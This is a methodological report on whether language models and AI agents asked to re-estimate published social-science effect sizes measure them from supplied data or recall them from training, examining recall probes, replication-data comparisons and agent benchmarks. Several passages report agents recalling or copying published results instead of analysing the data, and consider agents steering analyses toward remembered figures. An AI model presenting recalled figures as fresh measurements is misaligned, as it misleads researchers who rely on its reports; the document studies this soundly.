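# When a language model recalls a published estimate instead of measuring it

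## How a published number can reach a model's answer without measurement

Social scientists have begun to use large language models as measuring instruments. They ask a model to estimate an effect size from a dataset, a politician's left–right position from speeches, or the direction of a firm's earnings from its filings. The result is usually a point estimate, a single number. To check the model's accuracy, researchers compare its estimate with a published one and treat a close match as evidence that the model measures well. But the model's training text may contain the published number, in which case the model can match it by recalling it, without using the dataset, speeches or filings.

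A language model predicts words from the other words around them, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous general collection of text, the pretraining corpus. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or a fragment of one. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and solve tasks whose answers a computer can check. The finished model has only its weights, with no copy of the corpus to consult. But storing particular facts improves prediction, so the weights end up encoding a great many of them.

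Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, treat a model's response as a function of the prompt σ and the training data t from every stage. This report uses their notation to distinguish measurement from recall. A measurement is an answer that depends on the evidence in σ, while recall, or retrieval, is an answer that t settles whatever that evidence is. The test is whether the answer would change if the evidence changed. Every answer depends on t to some degree, since an untrained model could not process the prompt at all, so dependence on training is a fault only when the evidence in σ makes no difference to the answer.

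Ludwig and colleagues also define what a researcher wants from a text r as f*(r), the value that the researcher's own procedure, typically a careful reading by an expert, would give if time and money were no constraint. The function's only input is the text, so it does not use later information such as what reviewers wrote about the text or how the share price moved the next morning.

### What the corpus contains, and up to what date

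Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. About three quarters comes from web pages, 13.6% from 83.8 million academic documents that the team converted from PDF to plain text, and 6.9% from code on GitHub, where many researchers post their analysis scripts. A smaller share comes from papers on the preprint server arXiv. A published study could therefore enter such a dataset several times, through the paper itself, press coverage and the study's code.

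Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model's training data included a particular published number. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources, including synthetic data from other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

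A model cannot recall a result that appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, so the cutoff can help rule out recall even when the training data is secret. But a model often has two cutoff dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page, gives February 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff of the older Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the same model's training data runs to July 2025. The model could therefore have some knowledge of a study published in May 2025, so the later date is the relevant one for ruling out recall.

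A model's measured cutoff can also differ from the one its developer declared. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated questions to find when their answers deteriorate. It put the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared July 2024 and the model gave September 2021 when asked. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such gaps to old copies of pages in later web crawls and to near-duplicates that the developers' filters missed. The decline in knowledge can also be gradual. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public, and fits a model's accuracy with a high plateau, a downward slope and a low plateau. The release date is a safer bound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends it as a strict upper limit, provided nobody later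 adds newer information through the system prompt.

### Why a headline figure is easier to recall than an appendix table

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) uses "memorisation" loosely to mean that training has led a model to place unusually high probability on a specific sequence from its training data or a close variant of it. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that memorisation rises with the logarithm of model size and more than proportionally with the number of copies in the corpus.

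The clearest evidence about scholarly material comes from asking models for references. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them against bibliographic databases. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, the number of parameters and the number of scholarly works on the topic together accounted for 60% of the variation in reference quality. On their fitted curve, making a model ten times larger improves quality about as much as making the literature roughly 1,600 times larger. Larger models also recall less famous papers that small models miss. The real papers named by Meta's Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

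A model can also recall some parts of a bibliographic record more reliably than others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for well-cited papers, and the accuracy of the year was almost uncorrelated with citation count (r = 0.04). The model began reproducing records nearly verbatim at about 1,250 citations.

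Neither study asked for an effect size, so applying their findings about references to results is an analogy, though it seems a fair one. A headline estimate appears in the abstract, the press release, newspaper stories and later literature reviews, while a coefficient in an appendix table may appear only once, in a PDF whose columns were scrambled during conversion to text. Removing duplicates does little to reduce this difference. The Olmo team's deduplication discarded three quarters of its web documents, but it targets copied passages, not news stories that report the same percentage in different words. A model may still recall a number that appears rarely. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recitation of frequent sequences from recollection of rare ones, and recollection does occur without duplication, though less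 often.

### Four things that can leak

Training leakage occurs when a model's training data overlaps with a study's material in a way that affects the study's result. Contamination occurs when the training data contains the test items, their answers, or text that reveals the answers. For a published estimate, the training data can contain the number itself, the source text, later commentary on the result, or the analysis choices and code that produced it. A precaution against one of these may not guard against the others.

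In the simplest case, the prompt names a study or states its central claim, and the model recalls the effect size from its weights. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) checks for this with a recall probe, a question that identifies the study but withholds the data.

A model's training data can include the source text without the published estimate. Speeches, bills and transcripts of earnings calls are public, and if the model was trained on one of them, a paragraph may be enough for it to recognize the document. Its answer can then draw on the speaker, date and party, even if the researcher deleted all three from the prompt.

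Commentary is harder to exclude because it keeps accumulating. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) raises the possibility that the models it asked to score the tone of earnings calls had already absorbed the news coverage, analysts' notes and market reaction. Such outside knowledge apparently does not explain why different models in the study scored the same call differently. Two models with the same cutoff, October 2023, correlated at 0.62, and each agreed just as well, on average, with a third whose cutoff was fifteen months later. However, this comparison can only detect commentary that some models absorbed and others did not, because commentary they all absorbed would make their scores more similar.

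Forbidding a model to read commentary on a paper does not stop it from recalling commentary it saw in training. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) re-estimates the results of 324 papers with AI agents, programs that let a model write and run code over many steps. It forbids the agents to read any third-party critique, replication or reanalysis of the paper they are working on, but this rule covers only what they open during the run. The agents use Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the models may already have learned critiques published before then.

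An agent can recall a published study's analysis choices and still run a real calculation. Those choices, such as which observations to drop and which variables to control for, can decide the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas drew different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of researchers with different ideologies. If an agent applies the exclusions and controls it recalls, its estimate would still change if the data changed, so it passes the test for measurement, but it will probably match the published figure. That is harmless in a reproduction, which aims to recover a result by the original method. In a reanalysis, where the analyst is supposed to choose the method afresh, the match is little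 evidence of whether another analyst would have reached the same result.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) counters that a memorised result is hard to exploit when an agent must produce working code, because the agent would have to turn the result into a program, usually in a different language from the original. This argument has some force when a number has leaked, but less when scripts have leaked, since translating code between languages is routine for current models.

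### Exposure without recitation

A researcher might ask a model to continue a passage from the paper, see it fail, and conclude that the paper plays no part in its answers. The conclusion does not follow. The test looks for extractable memorisation, in which the opening of a training text draws out the rest word for word. What the researcher needs to know is closer to counterfactual memorisation: how much better a model does on a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. Measuring this means training the model again without the text, which no outside user of a commercial model can do. (Membership inference, which guesses from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in the corpus, is a cheaper substitute with troubles of its own.)

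Each of the two definitions can apply where the other does not. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, found that 55% to 90% of the sequences that a word-for-word criterion labels as memorised were consistent with simply being common, as "John Doe" is a likely continuation of many sentences about crime. A model can also benefit from content that it never saw in the original wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 further on reworded equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training. When they reduced the share of reworded items to the rate they estimate for real corpora,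 about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were only similar in topic barely changed the score.

No single standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates that the same team found in Olmo's training data. Some developers also produce rewordings on purpose. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline in which another language model refines academic papers from sources such as PubMed and arXiv before pretraining. The experiments on reworded duplicates concern puzzles and programming tasks, and nobody has shown gains of the same size for effect sizes, but a much-discussed finding appears in training data mostly as restatements.

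### What agreement can and cannot separate

Suppose a researcher gives a model the data of 100 published studies and asks it to re-estimate the main result of each. Let m be the share of the 100 estimates that the model recalls correctly, and let a be the share of the rest that it computes correctly from the data. The share that agrees with the published figures is then

c = m + (1 − m)a.

If 40 of the 100 agree, then c = 0.40. Solving for a gives a = (c − m)/(1 − m), and since a cannot be negative, m can be anywhere from 0 to 0.40. The model may have computed 40 results correctly and recalled none, or it may have recalled 40 and failed on the other 60. Using 10,000 studies would give the researcher a more precise c but would not help determine m, because there would still be one equation with two unknowns.

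Changing the data supplies the missing equation. Take a study in which the treated group averaged 10 points and the control group 8, with a standard deviation of 4. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. The researcher subtracts 1.6 points from every treated person's score, which leaves the spread as it was and brings d down to 0.1, and keeps the title, the variable names and the description of the study. A model that measures now returns 0.1, and a model that recalls still returns 0.5. If the researcher does this for all 100 studies, the 40 agreements split:

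| Share recalled, m | Accuracy on the rest, a | Answers that stay at the published value | Answers that move to the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Every row has the same agreement on the original data. The arithmetic assumes that the altered data are no harder to analyse and that the alteration does not itself stop recall. It also treats each answer as either recalled or computed, though real answers can fall in between. In the example, an answer of 0.3 can be written as w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.1 with w = 0.5, which gives equal weight to the published figure and the data.

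### Why this is more than benchmark contamination

The makers of a benchmark already know the answers to its questions and use it to learn how capable a model is. Nobody needs the model's answers themselves; Ludwig and colleagues observe that people do not deploy language models to solve SAT problems. If the questions leak, the score overstates the model's ability, but the makers can write new ones. A researcher who asks a model for an effect size wants the answer itself, as a new measurement to compare with the earlier one. If the model recalls the earlier estimate, its answer may be entirely correct but adds nothing to that estimate.

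Bayes' rule shows how fast the value drains away. Assume that a fresh analysis matches the published figure with probability 0.8 if the figure is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. A match from a model that never recalls then multiplies the odds that the figure is right by 0.8/0.05 = 16. If the model instead recalls the figure with probability m, and a recalled answer matches whether the figure is right or wrong, the factor becomes

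(m + (1 − m) × 0.8) / (m + (1 − m) × 0.05).

The likelihood ratio is 3.5 at m = 0.2, about 1.7 at m = 0.5, and exactly 1 at m = 1, where a match is no evidence at all. As m rises from 0 to 0.2, the chance of matching a correct figure rises from 0.80 to 0.84, but the likelihood ratio falls by more than three quarters.

A recalled figure keeps any error in the published one, and the model can add errors by mixing up similar studies. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 attached a survey-style title to the author list of a well-known machine-learning paper, in a field where several much-cited papers have nearly the same name. When the published figure is wrong, comparing answers with it penalises a model that measures. In a small example from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents recomputed a published table of 72 cells. One cell had two significance stars, although its z-score of 2.458 earned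 only one under the table's legend. Every reproduction therefore missed that cell, including those that matched the other 71, whereas a model that recited the printed table would have matched all 72.

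## AI agents that reanalyse 180 published studies

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, by Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, describes AI agents that received the data of 180 published studies and re-estimated one result from each. With the main model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the new estimate came within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d in 24% of the studies. In the notation of the previous section, c is therefore 0.24, but it is unclear how much of that is m, the share recalled. All the studies appeared between 2009 and 2018, before the training cutoff of every model tested, so their dates cannot rule out recall. The team ran a recall probe and varied how much of each article the agent saw. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the team used data from a replication, and these studies give the best evidence of how much the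 agents recalled.

### The studies and their human reanalysts

The studies come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers extracted claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences and tried to reproduce or replicate many of them. They sampled the papers at random within strata from dozens of journals, so most are probably not famous, and models are less likely to recall them than much-cited work.

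Of the 180 studies, 84 had already been reanalysed in Multi100, a project that Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. The project's 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 claims, at least five for each. The analysts had the original article as well as the data, but the organisers told them to plan the analysis themselves. The organisers decided in advance to count two results as the same if their values of d differed by no more than 0.05. By that rule, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original, and 57% did with a tolerance of 0.20. Every reanalysis matched in only 5 of the 95 studies that had a usable original effect.

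These figures show roughly how often a genuine measurement should agree with the published one. Competent people given the same data and the same claim miss the published effect about two times in three, because they choose different variables, exclusions and models. A match rate of 24% is therefore not suspicious, as 90% would be for an agent that made its own choices, though some of the matches could still come from recall.

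Holtdirk and colleagues took the other 96 studies from the wider SCORE collection. They dropped 71 of their 251 initial candidates, mostly because they could not obtain any data. For each added study, trained social scientists wrote the claim as a short sentence in everyday terms, such as that one condition raises an outcome relative to another, and left out the statistical specification.

### What the agent received and how the team scored it

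The agent received the paper's title, the claim, the dataset and, in the main condition, the whole article converted to text. It could write and run Python in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that kept nothing from earlier runs. It did not have the authors' code, whereas the agents in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) worked from the studies' replication materials. The team ran each study five times and stopped a run when it reached 100 messages or cost five dollars.

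An article usually prints the statistic that the agent is supposed to compute, so the team told the agent to report only a statistic produced by code it had run on the data. They forbade it to take values from the paper or from prior knowledge. They also told it to commit to a single analysis and to use the methods section as a guide. Afterwards, the team read reasoning traces, the model's written working, for signs of copying and found none.

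When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) piloted a similar set-up for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some of their agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data supplied. The findings came from a well-known study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. In response, Bertran and colleagues had another model audit the full transcript of every run. Such an audit catches an agent that never did the calculation, but it is much less likely to catch one that did a calculation and let a remembered figure influence it.

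Each run ended with a test statistic, which the team converted to a correlation and then to d. For a t-statistic from two equal groups, the usual conversion comes to roughly

d = 2t / √df,

where df is the degrees of freedom, a number close to the sample size. A t of 2.5 with 100 degrees of freedom gives d = 0.5, and the strict tolerance of 0.05 then allows t to move by 0.25 in either direction. With 10,000 degrees of freedom it allows t to move by 2.5, so that in a large survey an effect could vanish and still count as recovered. The team averaged d over the five runs and took the majority's conclusion.

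### How often the estimates agreed

For 11 of the 180 studies, no run with Claude Opus 4.7 produced a usable effect size. The team repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Analyst | Studies | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 169 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
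| GLM-5.1 | 170 | 31% | 55% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Multi100 studies only | 82 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| Human reanalysts, same studies | 82 | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The last column is the weakest evidence about recall. The original studies had reported a positive finding for every claim, so an agent that always answered "supported" would score 100% without remembering or computing anything. The agents did not always answer "supported", but a general readiness to believe published claims could produce much of the 80%, so the effect sizes are better evidence.

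Some of the agents' mistakes could only have come from running code. In nine runs, the agent ran a rank test on five observations and reported the test statistic, 15, as if it were a z-score, which converts to a Cohen's d of about 40,000. No such number appears in any of the articles. The team excluded these nine runs from the 6,300 it ran across all models and conditions.

Recovery also depended on the size of the original effect. At the strict tolerance, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 29% of effects below 0.2 and 33% of those between 0.2 and 0.5, but only about 15% of larger ones. If the model were reciting published figures, it would match large effects as often as small ones, assuming it remembered both equally well. In a fresh calculation, a different choice of control variables tends to move a large effect further in absolute terms. The pattern therefore fits calculation better than recitation.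 The paper does not draw this inference; it breaks the results down by size to look for inflated original effects.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either both recovered the published estimate or both failed to in 85% of studies, when about 58% would be expected if their successes were unrelated. Either explanation could account for this agreement. The models may have succeeded on the same studies because those datasets are tidy and suggest one obvious analysis, or because the same papers are prominent in both models' training data.

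### The comparison with human reanalysts

The 82 Multi100 studies gave the result that looks most like retrieval. The agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effects but at only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' average estimates, which came from the same data. At the strict tolerance, the agent recovered the original effect in 33 studies (40%) and the humans in 23 (28%).

Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent's instructions could explain this without recall. The agent was told to follow the paper's methods, whereas the Multi100 analysts could choose any specification they could defend. Following a paper's methods closely tends to produce the published number by calculation.

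We can calculate how much recall the gap would require if that reason played no part. Suppose the agent's own analyses match the original in 28% of cases, as the humans' do, and recall accounts for the rest of its matches. Then 0.40 = m + (1 − m) × 0.28, where m is the share of effects recalled, so m = 0.17. Recalling 17% of the effects would also raise the match rate at the wider tolerance, from the humans' 66% to about 72%, but the agent's rate was 65%. With 82 studies, this seven-point shortfall could be chance, and the agent's own analyses might be worse than the humans'. Still, the comparison shows no sign of large-scale recall.

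The two correlations are also less reliable than they look. Regressing the human estimates on the agent's gave a slope of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.56. The same regression for the original effects gave 0.96, well inside that interval. Each human figure is an average over several people who made different choices, so a few extreme reanalyses could weaken any correlation with it. The paper does not report the obvious comparison, the correlation between the human averages and the original effects in these 82 studies. If that correlation is also near 0.1, the low figure reflects the human averages and is not evidence about the agent.

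The results of the agent's five runs on a study tended to vary more where the human analysts had disagreed more. This pattern also counts against recitation, since we would expect it if the agent were making real analytic choices on ambiguous data. Numbers recited from memory would not be expected to vary with the ambiguity of the dataset, although they might vary for other reasons if the memory were uncertain.

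### The recall probe

The team also tested for recall directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and claim of each of the 180 papers, but not the data, and told it to rely solely on its training knowledge and not to "make up or guess". They asked whether it knew the paper (yes, uncertain or no) and asked for the main finding and its direction, the main test statistic with its degrees of freedom and sample size, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The model was to write "unknown" for anything it did not know.

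The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effects it recalled fell within 0.20 of the published effect.

This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the model can state the published effect on request and presents it as a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered about 41 effects when it had the data and none when it had only the reference. But it may remember more than this test shows, because a model with only a vague memory of an effect would follow the prompt and write "unknown". In the main task, the model isn't asked whether it is sure, and it has many more reminders, including the variable names, the sample size and the output of its first regressions. A model that cannot produce a coefficient from a title might still, after running three regressions, prefer the one whose coefficient looks familiar.

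The form of the questions lowers the count further. The paper describes the probe as asking for Cohen's d, but the printed prompt asks for a test statistic. Abstracts and news stories seldom give a t-value. They are more likely to report that a programme raised enrolment by 12 percentage points. A model that remembered this could put it only in the free-text description of the finding, and that would not be enough to compute d. Even a correctly remembered t-value cannot be converted to d without the degrees of freedom or the sample size. The published results do not separate wrong numbers from blanks, so most of the misses may be blanks. Even if the model gave a number for all 14 papers, zero hits would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 19%.

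Forcing the model to guess would have overstated how much it recalled. The median original effect in Multi100 was 0.43, so a model that always answered 0.4 would land within 0.20 of every effect between 0.2 and 0.6 without recalling any of them. The ban on guessing excludes these chance matches but also misses weak memories.

The team ran the probe only on Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest recovery rate of the three models. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 matched the published effect more often, so they have more matches that recall might explain, but no one has tested what they remember of these papers.

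A model's answer to "do you know this paper?" may also be a poor guide to how it behaves on the task. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) had language models play the participants in classic experiments and separately asked them to identify the source. One experiment used Joshua Knobe's vignette, in which people call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one. One model identified the experiment in every run and another in 5% of runs, and both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In the Trust Game, where one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back, both models usually recognised the experiment and both failed to reproduce the human result. The parallel is loose, because playing a participant is a different task from analysing a dataset. But it suggests that we cannot reliably tell which reanalyses were influenced by training by separating the 14 papers the model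 claimed to know from the 166 it did not.

### Taking the article away

In two further conditions, the team removed either the methods section or everything except the title and abstract. Recovery at the strict tolerance was 24% with the full article, 24% without the methods and 22% with only the title and abstract. At the wider tolerance, the rates were 50%, 52% and 46%, and the team found no reliable difference in statistical tests.

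The agent could have done well without relying on its training if it ignored the ban and copied the statistic from the results section. The abstract-only condition counts against this explanation. It removed the results section, and few abstracts print a test statistic, so the agent usually had nothing to copy, but it did almost as well.

The similar results across the three conditions do not rule out recall. The prompt always included the title and the claim, which are enough to identify a paper, and an agent reciting from memory would give similar results however much of the article it received. The results also fit Holtdirk and colleagues' explanation, which is that the claim and the structure of the dataset already suggest a plausible analysis, and further detail about methods changes little.

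If the methods section makes so little difference to recovery, following it closely can hardly explain why the agent's estimates resemble the original effects more than the humans' do. The instructions may matter in other ways, for example by sending the agent to the most obvious test of the claim. The team could check by repeating the human comparison with abstract-only runs. If the correlation with the original effects stayed near 0.46, the text of the article would not be the explanation, and the main candidates left would be the obvious test and recall.

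An experiment can test for recall only if it hides which study the data come from or makes the remembered answer wrong. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which is about selective reporting by agents, does both. It takes three experiments that are not well known, removes proper nouns, renames all the variables and changes the years. It then shuffles which participants count as treated, so that the treatment has no real effect in the new data and an agent that reported the published effect would be plainly wrong.

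### Replication data as a check on retrieval

The SCORE sample contains a similar natural experiment. For some of the 180 studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent received data from a replication instead. The title, claim and article were still those of the original study, and the fixed part of the prompt described the data as the original dataset. An agent that recited the published effect, or copied it from the article, would do equally well with either kind of data.

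New data usually show a smaller effect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports SCORE's own replications of 164 papers, found that just under half succeeded by the usual standard, a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. In Cohen's d, the effect fell from about 0.52 to 0.20, a difference more than six times the strict tolerance. An agent that measures the replication data correctly should therefore typically get an estimate outside that tolerance of the published figure.

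Recovery was indeed lower with replication data. Holtdirk and colleagues show the split in a chart and explain it by the tendency of replications to find weaker effects. They do not discuss it as evidence about recall, but it is the strongest such evidence in the paper. We can roughly estimate the difference from the reported totals. The agent recovered about 41 effects among the 169 studies. About 33 of these came from the 82 Multi100 studies, a rate of about 40%, and most of those studies had original data. That leaves about 8 effects, or 9%, among the other 87 studies, where replication data were more common.

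If the model recited the correct published effect for some share m of those 87 studies, every such recitation would count as a recovery, so m cannot exceed 0.09. Suppose the same ceiling holds for the Multi100 studies, where c was 0.40. The accuracy of the agent on the effects it did not recall is then at least

a = (0.40 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.34.

On these assumptions, the agent computed at least 25 of its 33 matches in that group. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes the model recalls both groups of studies equally well.

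That assumption could be false for at least two reasons. Original data may help a model recall the published estimate, because a model that has seen a study's scripts on GitHub may recognise the variable names, whereas a replication team will often have used different ones. Studies with shared data may also be better known than studies without it. In either case, the model's recall of the Multi100 effects would exceed the 9% ceiling.

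The gap between the groups also has a cause unrelated to recall. Before Multi100 began, SCORE had tried to reproduce most of the Multi100 studies with the original method, and Aczel and colleagues report that a paper was dropped from the pool if the attempt failed. Most of the Multi100 studies therefore had a published number that someone had already reproduced from the data. Some of the difference between 40% and 9% would remain even if every study had come with its original data. This weakens the gap as evidence but doesn't affect the ceiling, because a model can recite a figure whether or not it is reproducible.

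The ceiling applies only to outright recitation. An agent might remember the published effect but report the estimate the data support when the two clearly conflict. Given original data that support several estimates, the same agent might choose the one nearest to the figure it remembers. It would then agree with the literature too often on original data, yet show no sign of recall on replication data. The tolerance bands would also miss an agent that reported a value halfway between the published effect and the new one, such as 0.35 when the published effect was 0.5 and the new data gave 0.2. Detecting this would require comparing the agent's estimates with the replicators' own, preferably for studies in which the agent analyses both datasets.

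*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first of these comparisons, but it compares verdicts instead of effect sizes. The study used 39 claims from SCORE, of which 20 had met the replicators' criteria for success and 19 had not. Its agents read the original paper, analysed the replication data with supplied code and decided whether the claim had replicated. An agent that always accepted the published finding would be right in 20 cases, or 51%. The agent matched the human verdict in 77% of cases with GPT-5 and 67% with OpenAI's o3. GPT-5's 30 correct verdicts must include at least 10 of the 19 failures, where it went against the published result because of the new data. With GPT-5-mini, the agent scored 49%, no better than always accepting the published finding. Whether an agent follows new data therefore seems to depend on the model, so one model passing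 a check does not show that another would.

### Exposure that works through the calculation

Holtdirk and colleagues concede that, even without direct memorisation, having seen a study in training could affect a model's reanalysis in subtler ways. A model that cannot recall an effect size may still interpret the claim better, or write more suitable code, because the study was in its training data. It could also reuse exclusions and control variables that it recalls from the paper, as described in the previous section.

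None of the tests above would catch an agent that remembers a study's analysis choices. The recall probe covers results, not exclusions or transformations. An agent that applies remembered choices to replication data will still correctly find the smaller effect, and one that has only the abstract can still fill in the methods from memory.

The team came closest to testing for recall when it compared studies whose original code was public with studies whose code was not. If models were reusing scripts from their training data, recovery should be higher for the first group, but the results were similar for both. Authors who publish their code probably also keep tidier data, which should raise recovery in the same group, so the lack of a clear difference is mildly reassuring about both effects. The comparison is little help in detecting choices that the model could have learned from the articles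 themselves, since every study in the sample has a published article.

In Multi100, human reanalysts said they were already familiar with the original study in 8% of cases. The rate of matching the published effect in those cases differed from the rate in the others by no more than three percentage points. But all the reanalysts had the article open while they worked, so prior familiarity could add little. In the abstract-only condition, by contrast, the agent could learn how the original analysis was done only from the model's training.

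## What changes when the agent can see the paper, its results or its code

An agent can also pick up the published number while it works, from a PDF of the article, a results file in the replication package or a web search. This kind of leakage is easier to study than leakage through training because it usually leaves a trace in the log of the agent's actions, and researchers can measure its effect by including the material in some runs and withholding it from others.

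Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often web search exposes the answers to six sets of medical questions. Some searches returned only a link to a site that hosts the benchmark or its source exam. In other cases the agent opened a page that contained the question, and sometimes the answer too. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the team's main agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of the questions right when it had opened a page with the answer, compared with 84.4% when its searches had returned only suspicious links. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard. Across the six sets, the team estimates that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The main estimate of a published study is probably easier to find than an exam answer, because a search for the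 title leads straight to the abstract.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* reports that agents often copied the published results directly when early versions of its system gave them access.

### Running the original code with the names removed

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agent receives a paper's data and code, and is typically asked for one coefficient to three decimal places or for the measure with the largest effect in a figure. The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. It also included ten tasks that nobody can reproduce because necessary data are missing. The correct answer to these is "No Data".

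Research assistants removed titles, authors' names, result files and preregistration documents from the materials. The team then gave an AI agent the original PDFs and had it search the folders for anything they had missed. It found more names in file paths and links to personal repositories. During the test, the agents had no web access.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly with the model Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's Codex answered 62.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Much of the gap came from the 17.8% of tasks that Codex failed because it could not get code to run.

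These scores are far above the 24% to 34% in the previous section, but the task is different. An agent that runs the authors' code correctly will get the published number, so we should expect high agreement even if it recalls nothing.

### Two checks on memory

The team first compared the agents' scores on papers that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, and Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. If the agents relied on remembered results, they should have done worse on the later papers.

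For Claude Code, this comparison could hardly have detected recall. By the team's dates, only eight of the 54 papers appeared after its cutoff of April 2025, which at about four tasks per paper is some 33 tasks. Accuracy was also too close to 100% for recall to raise it much. Suppose the agent computes 96% of answers correctly, as it did on the later papers, and also remembers half of the answers to the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier papers would then be

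c = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.96 = 0.98.

Remembering half of all the answers would therefore add only two percentage points, far less than the chance variation in 33 tasks.

Codex had more room to improve. If it remembered 20% of the answers, its accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 70%. But its training cutoff is in doubt. The team used May 2024, which puts 23 papers after the cutoff. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* gives August 2025 for the same model. If that date is right, the model could have seen 17 of those 23 papers in training. That study also gives August 2025 for Opus 4.6, which would leave Claude Code with six papers after its cutoff instead of eight. The team reports a similar pattern when it dates papers by their first appearance as preprints, but doesn't give the figures.

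In the second check, the team asked the agents to infer each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%). It named the exact title for 18.5%, the authors for 20.4%, the journal for 27.8% and the year for 48.1%. Codex answered "unknown" for 92.6% of the authors, journals and years, and never got all four right. The team argues that a model recalling stored results would have recognised nearly all the papers.

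That doesn't follow, because in this test the model has to produce a bibliographic record from data and code, while recalling a result means producing a number from a description of a study. Someone may remember that asking people to think about accuracy makes them share less false news, and roughly by how much, without remembering the paper's exact title or all six authors. The effect-size probe in the previous section, which supplied the reference and required the result, was a closer test of whether the model can recall a result.

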